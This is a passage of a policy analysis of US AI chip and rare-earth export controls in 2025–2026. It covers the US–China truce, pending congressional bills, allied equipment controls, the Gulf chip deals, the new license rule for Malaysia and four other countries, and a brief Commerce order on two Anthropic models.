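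Neither measure took effect again when the year ended. BIS extended its suspension through January 10, 2027, in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), filed on November 5. Four days later, China extended its own suspension to the same date. *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (Fitzgerald, 2026) describes the two governments as formalizing an extension of the truce before an expected meeting between Trump and Xi.

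| Measure | Imposed by | Announced | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliates rule | United States | September 2025 | Suspended through January 10, 2027 |
| Wider rare-earth controls | China | October 2025 | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |
| Limits on exports to 16 American entities | China | April 2025 | Suspended for two months from November 10, 2026 |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States | China | December 2024 | Suspended until January 27, 2027 |
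| Licenses for seven rare earths | China | April 2025 | In force |
| Ban on dual-use exports to American military users | China | December 2024 | In force |

China has extended its suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities (Xinhua, *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities*, 2026). It has also extended its suspension of controls on strategic metals, but the ban on military users remains (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026). Beijing has therefore kept some restrictions in force throughout the truce and can restore the others within weeks.

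BIS extended the suspension of the affiliates rule without giving a reason or saying that the risk of evasion through subsidiaries had fallen. It had not yet considered the public's comments on the original rule. Together with the matching dates, this is strong evidence that whether the rule applies depends on the trade talks, not on how well it works. The rule will return in January unless BIS acts again, but exporters have little reason to expect it to stay in force.

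Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that restricting minerals gets results. They got one export control suspended, and H20 sales reopened after the magnet shortage. The truce also covered tariffs and other trade, so outsiders can't tell how much of it Beijing won with rare earths alone. But in the same week as the truce, Trump refused to let Nvidia sell China the B30A, a Blackwell chip.

#### A test in November 2026

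The rule on rented computing power, which took effect on November 19, 2026, showed that the United States could still tighten chip controls during the truce. BIS blacklisted Megaspeed on November 23. The next day, China extended its suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban (Xinhua, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026), although it could easily have retaliated by letting the suspension lapse.

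Beijing may care more about lower tariffs than about rented chips, or it may have already promised the extension at a summit the week before. It may also be waiting to respond. The new suspension ends on January 27, three weeks before data centers that already serve Chinese companies must have licenses, so Beijing can decide how to respond before the rule takes full effect.

Chip controls are likely to come up again in talks between Trump and Xi. The two had met three times in 2026 by late November and planned to meet again at a G20 summit, according to The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026). When Trump and Xi met in September, Senate Democrats held a news conference to press Trump on his dealings with Xi, and AI export controls were part of the debate, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

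### The case for flexibility

A government can bargain only with restrictions it can lift. If Beijing had known that the H20 ban was permanent, it would have had no reason to offer magnets in exchange for lifting it. Measured by chips delivered, Washington conceded little, because Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 soon after Washington allowed its sale.

The H200 decision is much harder to defend as bargaining, because neither government announced anything that China would do in exchange. Lifting a restriction in return for a concession teaches the other side that concessions work, whereas getting nothing in return teaches it to wait or to offer less next time.

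A steadier American policy probably would not have made China more willing to depend on American chips either. Smith and Burack estimate that China has spent over $150 billion on a domestic chip industry since 2014, and note that Xi called for "import substitution" in 2020, two years before the first AI chip controls. A three-month ban on one chip cannot explain such a long program, though it gave the program's supporters a good argument.

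Over several years, the policy has been less erratic than it appears from month-to-month news. Morrison Foerster describes the controls as growing "in fits and starts", with a clear long-term trend toward more restriction. A Chinese official planning for 2030 would probably give the trend more weight than the exceptions. The H200 policy is the largest exception, and Nvidia stopped shipping H200s under it within a year.

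### Limiting the president's discretion by law

Congress could make a control more believable by making it harder to trade away. As of December 9, 2026, three such bills were in the House's final version of the annual defense bill, according to The Business Times, and Congress was on track to pass them within days.

| Bill | What it would do | Status on December 9, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Give American buyers priority before chipmakers export advanced chips to China and similar countries | Dropped from the previous year's defense bill |
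| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block other licenses | In the House's final text |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring of exported AI chips | In the House's final text |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, with 150 days for allies to adopt similar controls | In the House's final text |

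Nvidia lobbied against the GAIN AI Act in 2025 with the White House's support. Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored the bill, told Huang at the December 2026 hearing that the company had spent $5 million on the effort, Faisal reports. BIS's January 2026 rule kept part of the bill's approach by requiring exporters to certify that sales to China won't delay American orders. But BIS can drop that requirement at any time, whereas repealing the Act would have required Congress.

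The AI OVERWATCH Act would keep the US from offering chips like the B300 in negotiations with Beijing, but it would not stop any known licensed sales. If the bill became law in December 2026, the ban would last until at least mid-2028, when the B300 will be about three years old. Chinese companies would know that they can't get such chips through a summit before then, but they would also know when the ban might end and could wait for it.

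The 30-day review of other licenses would bind the president less than it seems to. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't overturn an executive decision by a vote that bypasses the president. To block a license, both chambers would have to pass a resolution and, if the president vetoed it, override the veto with two-thirds majorities. Congress has long had a similar procedure for arms sales, but as of 2025 had never used it to stop one. The review would still make it harder for the president to announce a new chip policy on social media and carry it out before anyone could object.

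The Chip Security Act would strengthen deterrence more directly, because tracking chips makes smugglers more likely to be caught. By the calculation above, raising the chance of punishment from 10 to 25 percent would deter as much as multiplying every fine by 2.5. Tracking would also work under a president who often changes the performance limits, since BIS needs to know where chips are whatever the limit is.

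#### What the bills would cost

In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, former Representative Todd Tiahrt (2026) urges Congress to leave such measures out of the defense bill, warning that they could harm the American AI chip industry. The immediate cost to Nvidia would be small, because it has told investors to expect no revenue from China. The MATCH Act could cost equipment makers more. ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. However, negotiators softened the bill so that ASML could ask for American permission to service restricted machines there.

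Laws also take longer to update than regulations. In 1997 Congress required a 180-day wait before the president could raise the level at which exporters had to report computer sales, while ordinary processors kept getting faster. It cut the wait to 60 days in 2000. A statutory ban on "Blackwell-class" chips could become just as outdated if Huawei made equally good ones in large numbers. An end date is therefore useful, even though it encourages waiting.

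Binding the president could also provoke Beijing. China denounced the plan to add the three bills to the defense bill in July 2026 as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A president who could not loosen chip controls would have to offer China something else, such as lower tariffs, to keep it exporting rare earths.

Even a statute depends on the president to enforce it. In 2024, Congress passed a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or face a ban. In January 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it, and he repeatedly extended the order while he negotiated with Beijing. He could try the same with the chip bills. Companies that relied on such an order would still risk penalties, because the government generally has five years to bring an export control case,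 long enough for another president to take office.

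## Do allies and partners still trust American chip exports?

Foreign buyers still want nearly every Nvidia chip they can get, but many can't be sure what terms will apply to their next purchase. Governments that restrict their own companies' sales to China worry that Washington will drop a limit after persuading them to adopt it, which would mean their companies had given up business for nothing.

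The controls depend more on the Dutch and Japanese governments than on the companies that buy American chips. When a Malaysian data center company stops buying from Nvidia, the United States loses a customer, but if the Netherlands and Japan stopped restricting sales of chipmaking machines to China, SMIC could make more and better chips for Huawei, and limits on American chips would matter much less.

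### The Dutch and Japanese equipment controls

China is a large market for both countries' toolmakers. Tokyo Electron, for example, made about two-fifths of its sales there in the year to March 2025.

The United States restricted exports of chipmaking machines in October 2022 without waiting for the Netherlands or Japan. The following month, the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said her country would make its own assessment and not copy the American measures one for one. Japan's controls, on 23 types of equipment, took effect in July 2023, and the Dutch controls followed in September. Chinese factories therefore had nine to eleven months to buy the kinds of machines from Japan and the Netherlands that American firms could no longer sell them.

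In October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claimed control over some older ASML machines because they contained American parts. A year later the Dutch government put the same models under its own licensing, so ASML could apply to it instead of to BIS. When BIS issued a worldwide rule on chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan. The exemption gave both governments a reason to cooperate, since a government with adequate controls could decide on its own companies' exports.

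The H200 decision made this cooperation harder to defend at home. Nvidia could now sell China a chip that Washington had called too dangerous to export, and the US government would take a quarter of the proceeds, while ASML still could not sell China its best machines. The two policies can be reconciled. BIS argued that selling chips would strengthen the American technology ecosystem, and that argument does not apply to machines that help China do without American chips. But Dutch ministers have to explain that distinction to their parliament and to ASML, which is losing sales.

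Neither government is known to have loosened its equipment controls because of the H20 or H200 decisions. Both justify the controls by their own security, so the controls depend less on what Washington does. They may also be keeping the controls because they fear American pressure, and an outsider can't easily tell the two motives apart.

A Dutch company was caught up in an American reversal in 2025. On September 30, the day after BIS issued its affiliates rule, the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips whose Chinese owner was on the American blacklist. Beijing blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and carmakers around the world ran short of parts. Washington suspended the affiliates rule in November under its truce with Beijing, and the Dutch suspended their own order nine days later. The Dutch government said it had acted because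 of mismanagement, not at American request, but court papers showed that American officials had brought up the company's leadership with the Dutch months earlier. Europe bore much of the harm from the dispute, and Washington settled its part in talks with China.

The MATCH Act would put more pressure on both countries by giving them 150 days to adopt controls similar to American ones. Congress has a reasonable complaint, because gaps between allied rules let China buy from whichever country is most lenient. But the deadline would weaken the incentive BIS created in 2024 for governments to control their own exports, because Washington could still overrule a government that had done so in good faith.

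### What the Diffusion Rule did to buyers

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put 17 of the European Union's 27 members outside the top group. On the day of its release, two members of the European Commission expressed concern and argued that letting the whole EU buy American chips without limits was in America's own interest. Poland and Switzerland also objected. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) records strong criticism from allies in the middle group.

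These countries objected at least as much to how the rule ranked them as to the caps, which some would probably never have reached. Poland belongs to NATO and hosts American troops, yet the rule gave it the same default allowance as countries with no American alliance. Chips and computing services also move freely within the EU's single market, so treating Germany and Poland differently made little sense to officials in Brussels.

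For 18 months after BIS dropped the rule, governments could not know whether they would face a cap, a license requirement or neither. The Gulf states avoided some of this uncertainty by negotiating directly with Trump.

### The Gulf agreements

Trump visited Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates in the same week that BIS announced it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. In Abu Dhabi, he and the Emirati president presented plans for a five-gigawatt data center campus. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies building there.

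If G42's 100,000 chips a year were all B300s, their combined TPP would be 5.4 billion. The Diffusion Rule would have let a trusted company from the middle group install a total of about 5.1 billion per country by 2027. G42 would have received more computing power in one year than the rule allowed over nearly three.

The deliveries took longer than the announcement suggested. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300 chips each, provided they met security and reporting requirements. G42's allotment was a third of what it had reportedly expected per year, but more than twice the Diffusion Rule's ordinary cap for a whole country.

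In return for access to American chips, the UAE promised to align its security rules with American ones. The Emirati company G42 had already removed Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese companies before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. This is good evidence that chip access can secure a partner's cooperation. It is weaker evidence that partners trust the rules, because the Gulf states got their chips through a bargain with one president. They also still need licenses. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule restored the earlier license requirements for three country groups, including the one the Gulf states belong to.

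### Five countries on a new list

The same rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Johnson reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had determined that they posed a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Most of them had hoped to become centers for AI computing. Malaysia had attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

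The governments' first public responses were mild. Singapore called itself a trusted business hub and said it did not condone companies that used their links with Singapore to get around other countries' laws. A Thai vice minister said Thailand was prepared and would look more closely at data centers, while Indonesia asked its industry about the likely effects, according to Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*. Brazil's government was also studying the impact, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026).

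Malaysia's position changed over three weeks. On November 18, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani told data centers to comply and said the rules would give investors "clear direction". He also said Malaysia had not received evidence of illegal re-exports by data center tenants. After BIS blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies, the government told data center operators not to host or serve them.

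On December 1, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies but would not let those conditions keep Chinese or other foreign companies from investing and making chips there. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) quotes him describing a condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies go only to the United States. The published November rule instead covers the licensing of advanced AI chips for data centers, so he may have been talking about separate trade terms or have confused the two. If the head of an affected government can't describe the restriction clearly two weeks after it took effect, companies are likely to struggle too.

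Five days later Anwar sounded more worried. He said tens of thousands of workers could be affected, according to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026). He also said Malaysia was still negotiating and had begun working with Singapore on a joint response. He wanted the Association of Southeast Asian Nations to take a common position.

#### The exemption for American companies

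A buyer with American headquarters or an American parent company needs no license under the five-country requirement if the exporter reports the sale. The day after the announcement, Brazil's software industry association objected that this exemption would create inequality between Brazilian and American companies (Lucas, 2026, *Brasil é único país latino-americano em lista dos EUA*). Brazilian universities and research centers may also face extra procedures.

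For small buyers, the requirement may be stricter than the Diffusion Rule, which BIS had abandoned as too burdensome. That rule would have let a Brazilian university order about 1,700 H100s a year without a license. In November, BIS removed the rule's tiers and some of its license exceptions.

BIS can defend the exemption by pointing to Megaspeed, a little-known company with offices in several of these countries. A large American cloud company has much more to lose from a violation than Megaspeed does, and American investigators can reach its records and executives. But where a company is based is an imperfect guide to risk, since the Hao Global and Super Micro smuggling cases both involved American companies.

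The exemption also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors. This fits the aim of the American AI Exports Program, through which the administration promotes packages of American technology. A Malaysian competitor is likely to see the exemption as protectionism, even if Washington describes it as a security measure.

#### Does cooperation pay?

Malaysia had tried to show that it was a reliable partner by requiring a permit, from July 2025, for exports and transshipments of American AI chips. Indonesia had raided the office of Megaspeed's subsidiary after the FBI asked for help in tracing chips, and Ang reports that officials there found server racks with missing processors. BIS put both countries on its list sixteen months after Malaysia introduced the permit requirement.

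By Schelling's reasoning, a threat fails if those who comply suffer anyway, so a Malaysian official might conclude that the permits had little point. The American answer is that the permits did not stop the trade, and SemiAnalysis's estimate of the server trade through Malaysia and Indonesia supports this. As publicly described, the November rule lacks a clear way off the list. The Diffusion Rule at least offered larger caps to governments that aligned their controls with America's.

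Investors reacted to the reports about Megaspeed and the expectation of new limits before BIS issued the rule. On November 13, Teoh (2026) reported in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that bankers said about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centers had stopped.

*'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) quotes a property consultant in Johor who said investors had not left but had become more selective, especially about projects that depend on Chinese customers. A former manager of a Malaysian project said up to half of the future capacity that Southeast Asian operators had signed for might never be built. He spoke anonymously and gave no data, so his figure is a guess, but his explanation is plausible. He said operators had reserved electricity far ahead of demand and set aside about half of it for Chinese clients.

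Data centers and cloud computing made up 35 percent of all investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, or about $30 billion. The United States was the largest source of foreign investment overall, with about RM60 billion, but China and Singapore each contributed around RM38 billion. Malaysia therefore has much to lose by choosing either side, which helps explain why Anwar tried to accept the American conditions while keeping Chinese investors.

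### The order on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could cut off an AI model much faster than a supply of chips. On June 12, three days after Anthropic publicly launched Fable 5, Lutnick sent the company a letter that put Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, under export controls. A US official confirmed the letter to Bloomberg Government, whose *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented, and Anthropic described its terms publicly.

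The letter required a license to provide either model to any location outside the United States or to any foreign person inside it, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not separate users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for all customers, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order*.

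| Date in 2026 | What the Commerce Department did | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 | Required a license for any foreign person, anywhere | Anthropic disabled both models for everyone |
| June 26 | Lifted the requirement for Mythos 5 for listed organizations and Anthropic's foreign staff | Approved organizations regained Mythos 5 |
| June 30 | Ended the requirement for both models | Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, with tighter safeguards |

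The restriction lasted 18 days. According to Cyber Security News (2026), it followed warnings from Amazon executives and reviewers at the National Security Agency that users might bypass the models' safeguards. This was serious because the models could find unknown software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick said afterward that the government had spent two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests. The June 26 letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), also says that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on standards for releasing the models.

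Allied governments and companies got no warning and, at first, no exemption, and the Commerce Department had published no criteria. Some had been using the models for cyber defense, and the order cut them off along with potential attackers. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, French President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. They also note that the order stretched the long-standing view that using American software remotely from abroad is not an export.

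The order concerned models. A similar order on chips wouldn't stop Nvidia's chips already in a French data center from working, though it could cut off replacements and support. A government that fears losing American models therefore has a good reason to buy more American chips and run open-weight models on them. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models as one of several hedges, but warn that Beijing could restrict future releases too.

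### Hedging with American hardware

Many governments now pay for their own AI computing power, partly for this kind of protection. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. In October 2025 Nvidia announced that South Korea's government and its largest companies would deploy more than 260,000 of its processors. These projects give countries more control over data and over which models they run, but for now they depend on American chip designers.

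Almost no country can become completely independent. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of training the leading models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and that the United States and China have about 90 percent of the computing power used for such models. They think small and medium-sized countries can realistically control how they run models, but cannot train their own at the leaders' pace.

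Huawei is the obvious alternative supplier, but its sales abroad have been small. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system that would use 3,000 Huawei Ascend chips by 2026. Her office withdrew the statement a day later, and the trade ministry called the system a private project without government backing. Huawei said it had not sold Ascend chips in Malaysia. The week before the announcement, BIS had warned that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate American rules. If the chips had been 910Cs, they would have equaled about 2,300 H100s in computing power, a tiny fraction of what Megaspeed alone reportedly imported.

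Conditions are better for Huawei in Egypt, where buyers have needed a license for advanced American chips since 2023. Huawei opened a public cloud region in Cairo in 2024, so local customers can rent computing power without importing hardware. The region gives Huawei a foothold, but its existence doesn't show how many Ascend chips are there or whether customers chose Huawei because they distrusted Washington. Price and financing may matter more to them. Elsewhere, too, Huawei has had trouble turning interest into large deliveries, partly because it is short of chips at home.

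### "No other choice"

Defenders of strict controls can reply that partners complain but keep buying, and the record mostly supports them. Even after the Diffusion Rule and the H20 and H200 reversals, Nvidia's revenue more than doubled in the year to July 2026, with few sales in China. Within two days of the American rules' release, the Malaysian government told its data centers to follow them. Anwar himself said that Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its chip and electronics industries.

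Rising sales show that buyers need the chips, but they are a poor sign of trust in the seller. A company that fears a cutoff may even order more while it can, as Chinese companies did before the limits on high-bandwidth memory. The effects of distrust are more likely to appear first in contracts, loans and the choice of who supplies the models that run on the chips.

Buyers can keep using an American system for years without fully trusting it, as satellite navigation shows. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it afterward. European allies depended on GPS anyway, but they also paid for Galileo, which began service in 2016. During those years, a count of GPS receivers would have shown no loss of trust. AI chips are harder to replace than navigation satellites because a European or Korean substitute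 would have to catch up with chips that improve every generation.

The reply works less well for the Netherlands and Japan. The United States can't replace ASML, just as Malaysia can't replace Nvidia. Washington can use the American parts in ASML's machines to force the company to comply, and for some years the Dutch would have little defense against that. But Washington would still need Dutch officials to investigate suspicious exports and share what they learn. Those officials can work slowly if they think Washington will trade the controls away.

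The governments of buyers' countries could also cooperate less. Without their help, BIS can't obtain customs records or carry out police raids and inspections on foreign soil. Indonesia helped the FBI before BIS put it on the list, and Malaysia and Singapore are still investigating Megaspeed.
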